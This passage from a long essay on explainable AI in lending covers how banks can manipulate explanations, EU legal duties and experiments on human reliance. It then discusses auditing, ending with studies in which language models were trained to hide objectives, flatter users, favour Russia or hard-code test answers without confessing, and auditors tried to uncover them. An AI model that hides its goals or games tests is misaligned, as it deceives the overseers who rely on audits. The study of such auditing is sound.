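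income: 4 × (1 − 0.469) = +2.12  
debt: −2 × (1 − 0.375) = −1.25  
district: −2 × (1 − 1) = 0

According to this calculation, her address had no influence. The arithmetic is right, and the bank could argue that a comparison between neighbours is fair. Bordt and colleagues obtained a similar reversal in an artificial dataset with two groups of people.

A provider gains more control over its explanations by choosing which model to use. On the German Credit data, one type of model was right about 76% of the time and another 74%, so a bank could justify using either. For a typical person, fewer than half of the counterfactuals that worked for the first model also worked for the second. This was a simple experiment on one dataset. A bank that switched models would also change some of its decisions, so it could not choose its explanations with complete freedom.

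A regulator could remove some of these choices by prescribing the method and the reference data. If it required comparison with all applicants, the −1.36 for the district would reappear. Bordt and colleagues agree that researchers can rule out unreasonable methods and sometimes find good default settings, but they doubt an examiner could show that a bank should have used one accurate model instead of another.

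The fifth premise is that recipients can't tell a bad explanation from a good one. In one experiment that supports this, Bordt and colleagues trained one model on real breast-cancer diagnoses and another on random ones. The first model was right 96% of the time and the second 36%, yet their SHAP explanations were hard to tell apart.

The last premise is convincing for an examiner. If she resubmits the rejected application with another address, she learns at once that the address matters, whatever the bank's letters said. Wachter and colleagues likewise expect large-scale statistical analysis to be better than individual explanations at uncovering systematic bias. But an applicant usually can't run the bank's model, and the letter may be all she has. It may also prompt her to go to an examiner. Bordt and colleagues say that more research is needed on what examiners can establish by running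 a model.

The argument is therefore strongest against treating a provider's explanation as evidence that its model is acceptable, and is a weaker reason to withhold explanations altogether, since a counterfactual that an applicant can check is more useful to them than a bare refusal. Bordt and colleagues criticize only post-hoc explanations of single decisions. They expect much of their criticism not to apply to models that people can read directly, though they knew of no research that had tested such models between parties with opposing interests.

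### What the advice takes for granted

Even a bank that wants to help may give poor advice. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) examines counterfactuals alongside an older US practice, in which lenders must give rejected applicants the principal reasons for the decision, in practice no more than four.

Under one method in the official guidance, a lender looks for the factors on which an applicant's points fall furthest below the average for all applicants. The applicant of type 111 is 1.36 points below average for her address and 1.30 for her debt, so a notice would list her address first, while a counterfactual letter might leave it out. But the notice would not tell her that changing one of the two is enough. The guidance also lets a lender write "length of residence" without saying whether hers was too long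 or too short.

Barocas and colleagues argue that this difference reflects two aims. Principal reasons are meant to justify a decision by stating what counted most against someone, while counterfactuals are meant to help her decide what to do next. Counterfactuals are more useful for this when they involve features that are easy to change, so they tend to leave out features nobody can change, such as race. But she may need to know about those features to contest the decision.

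They also identify four assumptions behind such explanations. The first is that changing a feature corresponds to something a person can do. Suppose a lender considers both income and time in the current job, and tells an applicant to earn $5,000 more. If he finds a better-paid job, his time in the job drops to zero and the lender may reject him again. If he waits for a raise instead, both features improve, and he may need less than $5,000.

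The second assumption is that the training data show how hard different changes are to make. One lender's data might equate an extra year in a job with $5,000 of income and another's with $10,000, so the two lenders would give the same person different advice. Neither figure is based on how much effort the changes would take her.

The third is that a feature matters only for the decision in question. An applicant who needs better health insurance shouldn't stay in a job just because a lender values long employment. Conversely, a higher income would improve much else in her life, so it may be worth pursuing even if the program ranks another change as easier.

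Finally, lenders' advice can mislead applicants if the model changes, if moving in the recommended direction doesn't always help, or if there are more than two possible outcomes. Lenders regularly retrain their models, so an applicant who spends two years following the advice may be assessed by a different model. Wachter and colleagues suggest that a lender could agree by contract to honour its counterfactual for a certain period. A model might also give higher scores to people with two to four years in a job than to those with five, so an applicant who overshoots the target could do worse. Lenders also set interest rates, so an applicant who follows a counterfactual may get an expensive loan when different changes could have got her a cheap one.

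The last case shows that good and bad motives can lead to similar letters. A lender must choose a target interest rate, and might choose the one it thinks best for the applicant or the one that earns it the most. To choose well on her behalf, it would need to know about her health, her family and her plans. Barocas and colleagues call this an autonomy paradox, because the lender would have to intrude on her privacy to give her advice that respects her choices. They suggest that the law should at least require lenders to disclose how they generate explanations, and might also require them to act in the applicant's interest, as lawyers must for their clients.

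### Gaming, privacy and trade secrets

Providers also have their own reasons for saying little. One is the risk of gaming, in which people change a feature without changing what it is supposed to indicate. An applicant who learns that her address counts against her might register at a cousin's flat outside the district. If people with high debts do default more often in the district, the bank would now lend to someone as risky as before.

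Barocas and colleagues treat gaming as a special case of the gap between features and actions. An applicant advised to reduce her debt could pay it off from her savings, which leaves her with less to repay, or borrow the money from a friend, which only moves the debt to where the bank can't see it. Barocas and colleagues recommend building models on features that directly help cause the outcome, because improving those features improves the outcome too. On this view, the fear of gaming is partly a reason not to use the address at all. It is a poor reason for secrecy when the bank can check a feature, as it can check income against payslips, and a better one when the feature is easy to fake.

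The privacy of the people in the training data is a second reason. Models can retain information about these people, and explanations can reveal some of it. The risk is clearest when an explanation consists of past cases. The insurer that wanted to show drivers which past customers had influenced their premiums might have exposed those customers even without naming them, because they were so unusual. Wachter and colleagues consider counterfactuals safer because a provider can give them without disclosing anyone else's data. That is true if the program generates the altered applicant, but not if it uses a real customer's record.

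The third reason is to protect trade secrets. A company may have spent a lot of money on its model, and outsiders who see enough of the model's outputs and explanations can sometimes build a close copy. Wachter and colleagues write that counterfactuals are less likely to give secrets away because they reveal only a few dependencies. Barocas and colleagues warn that firms may reveal enough for others to reconstruct the model if they offer many varied counterfactuals or let people explore the effects of changes themselves. These claims are compatible because only the second is about large numbers of explanations.

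The applicant's interests conflict directly with the company's. She would benefit most from several options, or from a tool that lets her try out changes, but a company worried about copying or gaming is least likely to offer these. Some companies offer such tools anyway, such as Credit Karma's credit score simulator. When a company refuses, an outsider can't easily tell whether it is protecting an investment or avoiding scrutiny. One way around this, which European law has adopted, is to let a third party see information that the applicant may not.

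### What European law requires

In 2017, Wachter and colleagues argued that the GDPR's "meaningful information about the logic involved" meant a general overview of the system, and that the regulation gave people no binding right to an explanation of a particular decision. The word "explanation" appears only in a recital, a non-binding part of the preamble. The Court of Justice of the European Union, the final authority on interpreting EU law, has since taken a broader view.

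The case, C-203/22, began when a mobile phone operator in Austria refused a customer a contract that would have cost €10 a month. The operator relied on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. But her credit score was good, according to the commentary *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025). An Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had infringed the GDPR because it had neither given her meaningful information nor sufficiently explained why it could not. The court that had to enforce this decision asked the CJEU what the company had to do in practice.

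According to its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the CJEU ruled on 27 February 2025 that a company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied in a way that lets the person understand which of her data it used and how. Sending her the algorithm is not enough, because that would be neither concise nor intelligible. It could be appropriate to tell her how far a change in her data would have led to a different result, which is much like a counterfactual.

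So the hypothetical bank could not comply by sending the applicant the formula 4I − 2D − 2P − 1. A letter that mentioned only her debt would probably fall short too, since she would not learn that the bank had used her address. The words "actually applied" also count against taking reasons from a surrogate that uses different features from the model. But a company whose model has several hundred features would still have to decide what to leave out, and the press release gives no method for choosing which changes to mention. The ruling therefore reduces but does not end the discretion that worries Bordt and colleagues.

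The CJEU ruled that if a company believes the information contains trade secrets or other people's protected data, it must hand that information to the supervisory authority or court. The authority or court then weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see. National law may not make it a rule to deny access whenever a trade secret is at stake. The company no longer decides alone what counts as a secret, and someone independent can examine its claim without showing the model to an applicant's competitors or imitators.

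The safeguards in the GDPR apply to decisions that a company makes solely by automated means, so they may not help an applicant whose loan officer actually made the decision. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act fills part of this gap. It covers decisions that an organisation bases on output from certain high-risk AI systems, even if a person is involved. If such a decision significantly affects someone in a way she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights, she can ask the organisation to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness count as high-risk, according to Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules*.

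The date this right takes effect is less clear. *EU AI Act Article 86*, a guide for organisations that use AI, gives the original date as 2 August 2026. On 27 July 2026, an amending regulation known as the Digital Omnibus on AI came into force and postponed the main duties for systems such as credit scoring to 2 December 2027. According to the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI*, those duties are in Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX and is not among the eleven changes listed in the independent guide *Digital Omnibus on AI*.

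On this reading, Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026. But Section 1 of Chapter III contains the rules that classify systems as high-risk, so a bank could argue that the right has nothing to apply to until 2 December 2027. Until a court or regulator settles the point, a rejected applicant has a firmer claim under the GDPR if the bank's decision was fully automated.

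## Trust, understanding and appropriate reliance

When a loan officer makes the final decision, both the officer and the applicant need an explanation. The bank hopes that an explanation will help the officer judge when to follow the model's recommendation and when to overrule it. Many experiments have tested whether explanations help in this way, but their results depend on what the researchers measured.

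### Four things an explanation might improve

- Trust is an attitude, the officer's willingness to count on the model.
- Felt understanding is his sense that he knows how the model works.
- Predictive understanding is his ability to say what the model will output for a given application.
- Appropriate reliance is a pattern of behaviour. He follows the model when it is right and overrules it when it is wrong.

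An officer can have any of the first three without relying on the model appropriately. An officer who has learned the loan predictor's one-sentence rule can predict all 1,000 of its outputs, but he can't tell from the rule which of the 450 rejected applicants would have repaid. A colleague might find a chart of feature scores clear and still predict the model's outputs badly.

Suppose the officer reviews 100 applications for which the bank knows the right decision. The model gets 70 right and 30 wrong. Each cell of the table shows the officer's number without an explanation, followed by the number with one.

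| | Officer follows the model | Officer overrules the model |
|---|---|---|
| Model right (70) | 56 → 63 | 14 → 7 |
| Model wrong (30) | 12 → 21 | 18 → 9 |

With the explanation, the officer follows the model 84 times instead of 68, so he seems to trust it more. But he makes 72 correct decisions (63 + 9) instead of 74 (56 + 18). A bank that measured only how often he agreed with the model would wrongly judge the explanation a success.

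For yes/no decisions, the effect is easy to calculate. Let a be the share of cases in which the model is right, g the rise in how often people follow it when it is right, and h the rise when it is wrong. The share of correct decisions then changes by

a·g − (1 − a)·h

which here is 0.7 × 0.10 − 0.3 × 0.30 = −0.02. If an explanation makes people more compliant across the board, g equals h and the change is (2a − 1)g. This is positive whenever the model is right more than half the time. An explanation can therefore improve decisions without helping anyone to recognise a mistake, as long as the model is good enough.

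### Earlier experiments

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) observed in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that several earlier studies had found people made better decisions with an AI that explained itself, but the AI would have done better still on its own. In one of these studies, people spotted deceptive hotel reviews 51.1% of the time on their own and 74.6% with the AI's help, while the AI alone spotted them 87.0% of the time.

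Bansal and colleagues therefore chose cases on which the AI was about as accurate as people. They recruited 1,626 online workers, who either judged whether reviews of beer or books were positive or answered logic questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test. Some saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence, while others also saw an explanation, such as highlighted words in a review. Each condition had about 100 participants.

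On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's recommendation and confidence reached 89%, and those who also saw an explanation of the recommended answer reached 88%. Explanations brought no significant gain on the book reviews or the LSAT either. On the beer reviews and the LSAT, they raised accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong. The book reviews were an exception, perhaps because most people could see the AI's mistakes themselves. Everyone who had the AI's help also saw its confidence, so the experiment didn't test whether explanations are better than a recommendation alone.

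*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It expressed differences in performance as Hedges' g, roughly the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). On a test where scores had a standard deviation of 10 points, that loss would be 2.3 points.

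In the studies Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed, explanations from the AI made no significant difference to how well people and AI performed together. Whether the people or the AI performed better alone mattered much more. Working together brought a gain (g = 0.46) where people were better than the AI, and a loss (g = −0.54) where the AI was better. In one study, an AI was 73% accurate both at detecting fake hotel reviews and at classifying photographs of birds. People alone scored 55% on the reviews and 81% on the birds. With the AI, they scored 69% and 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to follow the AI.

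They suggest that researchers pay less attention to explanations. This goes further than their evidence, because an average effect close to zero could hide explanations that help with some tasks and do harm with others. The results varied enormously between experiments, and there were too few experiments to test whether the effect of explanations depends on, say, the type of AI.

### Models that people can read

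Rudin would give the officer a readable model instead of an explanation of an opaque one. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested what people do with such a model. They registered their hypotheses in advance and ran four experiments with 3,800 online participants in total. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear model, which works like the loan score. The model used either two features (bathrooms and floor area) or eight. Some participants saw its weights, such as $350,000 per bathroom, and others saw only its predicted price. The predictions were almost always identical across these versions, so differences in behaviour came from how the researchers presented the model.

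In the first experiment, people who saw the weights of the two-feature model guessed its predictions most accurately. They were also slightly more confident in its predictions than people who saw the eight-feature model as a black box, though this difference did not recur in the second experiment. But they did not follow the model more closely, even though they would have done better on ordinary apartments by accepting its predicted prices.

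Seeing the weights also made people worse at correcting one large mistake. The model overpriced an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms because it added $350,000 for every bathroom. People who saw the weights stayed closer to this inflated price than people who did not. The second experiment, which used lower prices, had the same result. In the third, people wrote down their own estimates before they saw the model, and the difference disappeared. In the fourth, the difference came back, except among people who had read a warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of rooms.

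The researchers think that the extra numbers distracted people from the odd apartment. Their experiments covered only one kind of model and one task, and the participants were not estate agents. Still, a bank could easily try both remedies. The officer could record his own view before he sees the model's prediction, and the software could flag unusual applications.

### Experiments with language models

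Language models usually explain their answers without being asked, though not always faithfully. Three recent papers tested whether these explanations help people decide which answers to accept.

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) asked 308 people difficult factual yes/no questions. A fictional assistant offered answers, half of them wrong, with or without an explanation and links to sources. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) had 125 people with a high-school education judge a model's answers, half of them wrong, to problems from an entrance exam for India's top engineering colleges. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave 80 people LSAT questions with answers from ChatGPT-5, 60% of which were right.

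| Task and help | Right answers people accepted | Wrong answers people caught | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts: answer only | 67.2% | 21.8% | 44.5% |
| Facts: with explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% | 47.7% |
| Facts: with sources | 73.4% | 31.8% | 52.6% |
| Science and maths: answer only | 60.4% | 45.8% | 53.8% |
| Science and maths: with the model's chain of thought | 75.0% | 46.0% | 60.4% |
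| Science and maths: with an argument for the answer | 74.0% | 42.0% | 58.3% |
| Science and maths: with arguments for and against | 67.7% | 53.1% | 60.4% |
| LSAT: answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| LSAT: with explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

(For the factual questions, the last column is the average of the other two. For the LSAT, people had to pick the right answer themselves to count as catching a wrong one.)

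In all three experiments, explanations led people to accept more of the right answers. The effect on wrong answers varied. On the factual questions, people caught fewer wrong answers but still made slightly more correct decisions overall. Kim and colleagues deliberately chose questions that most people get wrong, so the low scores are not typical. Sources worked better than explanations, although 189 of the 308 people never clicked on a source.

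In Palod and colleagues' study, people accepted 54.0% of wrong answers when shown a chain of thought and 54.2% without one. The abstract says that chains of thought make people accept more answers whether or not they are correct, but these figures don't support that for wrong answers. Arguments for and against an answer look more promising, but with only 25 people in each group, the improvement amounts to about seven wrong answers out of 100. Palod and colleagues report no significance tests in the main text. Bansal and colleagues had earlier shown people arguments for two competing answers, with about four times as many people per group, and found no significant gain.

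The same experiment shows how unreliable people's sense of understanding an AI can be. In 83% of cases, people said the one-sided argument helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer, compared with 56.5% for the chain of thought. But a different model had written the one-sided argument after the AI had answered.

Cohen and colleagues observed a similar gap in a smaller experiment, in which 27 people solved visual puzzles in three stages. They were right 37.0% of the time on their own, 49.8% after seeing the AI's answer and 48.8% after also seeing an explanation. Their confidence on a 1-to-5 scale hardly changed when they saw the answer (from 3.66 to 3.61) but rose to 3.81 with the explanation. In a follow-up with 100 people, no kind of explanation was significantly better than the AI's answer alone.

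The large gain on the LSAT is therefore the main evidence that explanations can improve reliance. Each group had only 20 people, and the paper gives the same test statistic for accuracy and for catching errors, so one may be a mistake. But people who saw explanations did better than both the AI alone and people who saw only its answers.

One possible reason is that readers can check a written argument about a logic question step by step, which is harder with a pattern of shapes. For the LSAT questions used by Bansal and colleagues, one of the researchers wrote a supporting argument for every wrong option. Cohen and colleagues reused these explanations and found that people caught 36.2% of the wrong answers with them and 47.5% with ChatGPT-5's own explanations. The language model's arguments for wrong answers may have contained more visible flaws. In a similar result from Kim and colleagues,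 people accepted 69.7% of wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself and 83.3% when it didn't. Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers had such contradictions. One included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, followed by population figures of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America.

On this account, an explanation improves reliance if it looks different when the answer is wrong. A bare list of the features behind a rejection looks the same either way, so the loan officer would probably learn more from payslips he can check. Meske and colleagues want language models to write narratives, but if a model can write as sensible a narrative for a bad recommendation as for a good one, the narrative will make people trust the recommendation without helping them judge it. Newer language models could make this worse if their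 wrong arguments contain fewer visible flaws.

### The dispute over user studies

Only experiments on people could have revealed these effects, but few papers on explainable AI include any. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, found 18,254 papers on the subject in a large database. Only 253 had a phrase such as "user evaluation" or "human experiment" in the title or abstract. The researchers read these and found that 128, or 0.7% of the total, had tested a method on people. Thirteen of the 128 did not report how many people took part, and some studies only asked participants whether they found the method explainable.

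The 0.7% figure is almost certainly too low, because the search terms omitted "user study", a common name for such an experiment. The abstract of Bansal and colleagues' paper refers to "user studies", so the search would probably have missed it. Suh and colleagues also cite a review of 300 papers from leading conferences, one in five of which had evaluated a method with users. That estimate is more plausible, at least for leading conferences, but it still means that most papers do not test their methods on people.

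Biecek and Samek, who want more tools for developers, object to treating user studies as the ultimate test. They complain that reviewers' demands for studies with a wide range of users make advanced tools for AI specialists difficult to publish. Testing the wrong people can also mislead. For example, testing a method meant for expert radiologists on inexperienced medical students may give a false picture of it. Biecek and Samek propose that a method is good if it measurably benefits its intended audience. Samek also co-authored *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) 2.0* (Longo, Brcic and colleagues, 2023), which says it is still unclear how researchers should evaluate explanation methods.

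Suh and colleagues are right that explanations meant to guide reliance need to be tested with people. Only an experiment can show whether an explanation helps loan officers catch more of a model's mistakes, and it has to include cases the model gets wrong and measure the officers' decisions instead of asking for ratings. The same need for testing applies to explanations for managers who must justify a decision and for applicants who want to contest or change one. An engineer can check that a counterfactual is true by running the model, but has to test it with applicants to learn whether they understand it.

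Biecek and Samek are right about scientific discovery, where independent data must confirm a pattern whether or not anyone found the explanation helpful. Suh and colleagues accept this exception but think it covers only a small part of the field. A user study also cannot establish that a bank has met a legal duty, which is for a regulator or court to decide.

Biecek and Samek are right that lay users' opinions are irrelevant when the goal is to find faults in a model. A readable model may serve a developer well even if it distracts other people. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues designed their three-bathroom apartment example by looking at the model's weights, and say that this would have been harder with a black box. But developers can misread explanations too, and most of the data scientists in Krishna and colleagues' survey had no principled way to choose between conflicting ones. A researcher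 could test a debugging tool by planting a known fault in a model and counting how many engineers find it with and without the tool. This user study would measure the benefit that Biecek and Samek ask for.

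## Explaining, auditing and controlling a model

Explaining, auditing and controlling a model are separate activities with different criteria for success, though people often ask for an explanation when they want an audit or more control. For example, an engineer who finds a planted fault has not yet fixed it or shown a regulator that the model has no others.

| Activity | Question | Access needed | What success establishes |
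|---|---|---|---|
| Explaining | How does the model produce its outputs? | Enough to find out what drives the outputs, which may mean the weights | Someone has a true account of the model that they can understand |
| Auditing | Does the model meet a stated standard? | Usually at least the ability to run the model | A verdict that people who don't trust the provider can rely on |
| Controlling | Can we make the model's behaviour meet a requirement? | Power over the model, its inputs or the use of its outputs | The behaviour meets the requirement |

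Ciatto and colleagues write that extracting rules from a predictor lets people inspect it, while injecting rules gives them more control over it.

Explaining, auditing and controlling a model can each be done without the other two. Suppose a regulator requires the approval rate in the district to be at least 80% of the rate elsewhere. An auditor can count decisions and report that the bank fails this requirement, without knowing why it fails. An applicant who receives the bank's exact rule has a complete explanation of its decisions, but she can't change the rule or judge from it alone whether it is acceptable. The bank could also program its payment system never to pay out more than £10,000 without a manager's signature. This controls the largest automatic loan even if nobody has explained or tested the predictor, but it doesn't help the 50 rejected applicants of type 111, because a limit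 on payments can't turn a rejection into a loan.

### Auditing the loan predictor

The predictor approves 450 of the 680 applicants outside the district (66.2%) and 100 of the 320 inside it (31.3%), a gap of 34.9 percentage points. If the predictor ignored the address and approved everyone with a high income, it would still approve only 150 of the 320 district residents (46.9%), because a smaller share of them have high incomes. The address therefore accounts for 15.6 points of the gap, and the difference in incomes for the other 19.3.

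Comparing people with similar finances isolates the effect of the address. Among applicants with a high income and high debt, the predictor approves 150 of 150 outside the district and 0 of 50 inside it.

The auditor can't reach a verdict from these figures until someone states a standard. The table applies three possible standards to the current predictor and to one that approves everyone with a high income.

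| Standard | Current predictor | Predictor that ignores the address |
|---|---|---|
| Approval rates are equal inside and outside the district | Fails (31.3% and 66.2%) | Fails (46.9% and 66.2%) |
| People with the same income and debt have equal approval rates | Fails (0% and 100% for high income and high debt) | Passes |
| Changing only the address never changes a decision | Fails for 200 of 1,000 applicants | Passes |

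No fixed rule that uses only income and debt would give the two areas equal approval rates, unless it approved everyone or nobody. To equalise the rates, the bank would have to take the address into account, which would break the other two standards. An auditor can't resolve this conflict by studying the predictor more closely, because it is a disagreement about what the bank owes its applicants.

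Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, define an audit as a systematic evaluation against predetermined criteria. Sometimes a law sets those criteria, and their main example is New York City's Local Law 144. It bars employers in the city from using an automated hiring tool unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The auditor must calculate selection rates and impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations of these. An impact ratio is a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. For the loan predictor, the district's impact ratio is 0.47, and would be 0.71 if the predictor ignored the address.

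Even this law leaves so much to the auditor that two competent auditors could reach different results on the same tool. It calls for enough historical data to be "statistically significant" but doesn't specify a statistical model. Auditors may not infer a candidate's missing race or sex, so the relevant calculation excludes candidates who didn't state theirs. If too little data remains, auditors may use test data, but the rules don't specify how to create it.

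### What access an audit needs

Cen and Alur argue that auditors should have at least black-box access, the ability to run the model on inputs of their choice and see the outputs. Access to the training data or procedure is not enough, because the same data and procedure can produce models that behave differently. They compare black-box access to crash-testing a car, and access to the weights to also inspecting every component. Black-box tests also work on any kind of model and reveal few trade secrets.

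But a model can pass a black-box test even if its developers were careless. Cen and Alur accept that such tests reveal nothing about what developers intended or how they worked. Around 2017, for example, Facebook's news feed gave emoji reactions five times as much weight as likes when ranking posts. The company's own data scientists later found that posts drawing angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation. Cen and Alur suggest that an earlier audit of the training procedure might have made the company justify or abandon that weighting.

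*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) argues that auditors should have two kinds of access beyond black-box access. White-box access covers the weights, the values inside the network and the ability to train the model further. Outside-the-box access covers information about how developers built and deployed the model, including its training data and internal test results.

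Their main argument is that a finite number of tests can reveal a failure but can't, without further assumptions, rule one out. Large models accept far too many inputs for anyone to try them all, and some failures occur only on unusual ones. For example, an auditor might worry that a language model gives conservatives and liberals different answers to please them. She could compare answers in many conversations and still miss the ones where it does this. She would have stronger evidence that the model treats them alike if she could also show that nothing inside it distinguishes the two groups.

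Casper and colleagues disagree with Cen and Alur less than their title suggests, because Cen and Alur call black-box access a minimum and say it is often not enough. Both papers discuss the risk of leaks. Casper and colleagues propose that developers could let auditors run analyses remotely without copying the weights, or invite them to work on site, as nuclear inspectors do.

Much of what Casper and colleagues want auditors to do with white-box access doesn't involve explaining the model. An auditor can use the model's gradients to search for inputs that make it fail, or train it a little further to see whether harmful abilities return. She learns under what conditions the model fails, but not necessarily why. Casper and colleagues also want auditors to use interpretability tools, which are meant to show how a model works inside, but whether these tools improve audits is a separate question.

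### How explanations could speed up an audit

In *XAudit* (Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri, 2022), an auditor wants to know whether a hidden model is sensitive to a certain feature, such as an address. She knows the model's type, for example a decision tree. She submits inputs one at a time, and the provider returns each output with an explanation of an agreed kind.

Without explanations, she can submit pairs of inputs that differ only in that feature until one pair gets two different outputs. If a share ε of all pairs would reveal the sensitivity, the chance that n random pairs all miss it is

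(1 − ε)ⁿ

Changing the address alters the decision for 20% of the bank's applicants, so the auditor has a better than 95% chance of discovering that the address matters if she tests 14 randomly chosen applicants. If changing it altered the decision for one applicant in 1,000, she would need to test about 3,000 for the same chance.

Yadav and colleagues prove that one counterfactual explanation is enough for an auditor if the model is linear. A linear model separates approvals from rejections with a flat boundary, and the shortest path across that boundary runs in the direction of the weights. The loan score is 4I − 2D − 2P − 1. If all three features could take any value, the smallest change that would bring an applicant of type 111 to a score of zero would raise I by 0.167 and lower D and P by 0.083 each. The auditor can infer from the change in P that the address has a nonzero weight.

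A real address is a yes/no feature, so it can't change by a twelfth. With such features, the nearest counterfactual may change only the debt, as in the bank's 450 letters. The proof therefore doesn't apply to the bank's applicants, even though the score is linear.

Other explanations helped less reliably. An anchor describes a region of inputs that all, or nearly all, get the same output. In the worst case, the auditor learned no more from anchors than from the outputs alone. In an experiment on income data, typical anchors more than halved the number of queries needed to learn a linear model to a given accuracy. For decision trees, the explanation was the path of tests that led to the output. On data about credit defaults, an auditor who saw these paths needed 54 queries on average to find out that a large tree used the borrower's sex, compared with 905 for random testing. On data about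 forests, the gap was smaller, at 2 queries compared with 9.

All these results assume that the provider tells the truth. If it answers every question from a different model, the auditor can't detect this from the answers. If only the explanations are false, she can check them, but that may take more samples than auditing without them. Yadav and colleagues calculate that checking an anchor's claimed precision to within Δ takes a number of samples proportional to 1/Δ². Random testing for a sensitivity that affects a share Δ of pairs takes a number proportional to 1/Δ. Ignoring constants, when Δ is 0.01, checking the anchor takes roughly 10,000 samples and random testing takes roughly 100. They therefore recommend random testing over anchors when the provider is likely to lie.

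In *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024) consider an auditor who wants to know how many of a model's explanations are inaccurate. They treat a local explanation as a simple rule together with the region of inputs where the rule is supposed to hold. The auditor receives a random sample of cases with the model's outputs and explanations, much as a consumer group might collect letters from a bank's customers, and can't choose the inputs herself.

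To check a rule, she needs other cases from its region. The rule "The bank rejects people with high debt in the district" covers 120 of the 1,000 applicants, so even a small sample should include several. If a region covered one applicant in a million, she would need millions of letters. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that the number of cases needed grows roughly in inverse proportion to the smallest region's share of the population.

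The region that a local explanation covers can become extremely small when a model has many features. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg construct an artificial example with d features in which any linear local explanation of certain inputs either is wrong for at least a sixth of its region or covers at most 3^(1−d) of the population. With 20 features, that is about one case in 1.2 billion. They expect practical explanations of images to have a similar problem, and conclude that someone who sees only decisions and explanations often can't verify the explanations. Their theory doesn't cover Shapley values, which don't define a region.

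An auditor with black-box access would be better off, because she could make up applications inside the region and submit them. But Bordt and colleagues argue that with such access she could test the model directly for the property she cares about. Casper and colleagues point out that providers can also produce misleading explanations deliberately. Explanations can greatly reduce the work of an audit when the auditor has good reason to trust them, but an audit can be done without them.

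### Blind audits of language models

Auditors can also produce their own explanations by using interpretability tools on a model's internals. In 2025, Anthropic tested whether auditors with such tools could find a problem without knowing what it was. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), one group trained a language model to exploit known biases in reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training, and not to reveal this objective. Other teams then investigated the model with behavioural tests, interpretability tools and analysis of the training data.

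Three of the four teams found the hidden objective. Their success depended heavily on samples of the training data, and the fourth team, which had no access to that data, failed. This suggests that information from outside the model mattered at least as much as an explanation of its inner workings, but one team's failure is weak evidence because teams also differ in skill.

Human auditors can't repeat such an experiment once they know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* therefore describes an AI program that attempted the same task with chat, data analysis and interpretability tools. It found the hidden objective in 13% of attempts, and in 42% when the researchers ran many copies and pooled their findings. Interpretability tools and a search of the training data were key to its success. But the researchers had also used this task to develop the program,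 so it may do worse on other tasks.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger comparison. They trained 56 language models to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and not to confess to it. A program based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. An investigation succeeded if one of the program's ten final guesses was right.

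With ordinary chat alone, the auditor succeeded in 35.5% of its attempts. The three best tools raised this to between 51.6% and 58.0%. Each used a second language model to write many varied prompts, such as text for the target to continue instead of answering as an assistant, and none examined the target's internal values. On the models that were easiest to audit, tools that did use internal values raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models trained more strongly against confessing, the average success rate with those tools was slightly lower than with chat alone.

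In one case, an explanation helped but was not necessary. Some models were sceptical about AI regulation, but only when discussing specific legislation. With chat alone, the program discovered this in one of 16 attempts on one such model. With a sparse autoencoder, the kind of tool that XNNTab uses to find readable features, it found features related to regulation and succeeded in 8 attempts. With two of the tools that only generated prompts, it succeeded in 15.

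In other cases, the program had the right evidence but drew no useful conclusion from it. One model wrote code that passed tests by storing the expected answers instead of solving the problem. The sparse autoencoder revealed features about the format of programming problems, but the program kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Sheshadri and colleagues think the gap between a tool's findings and an investigator's conclusions may narrow as these programs improve. They also warn that deliberately implanted behaviours may be easier to find than ones that arise in ordinary training.

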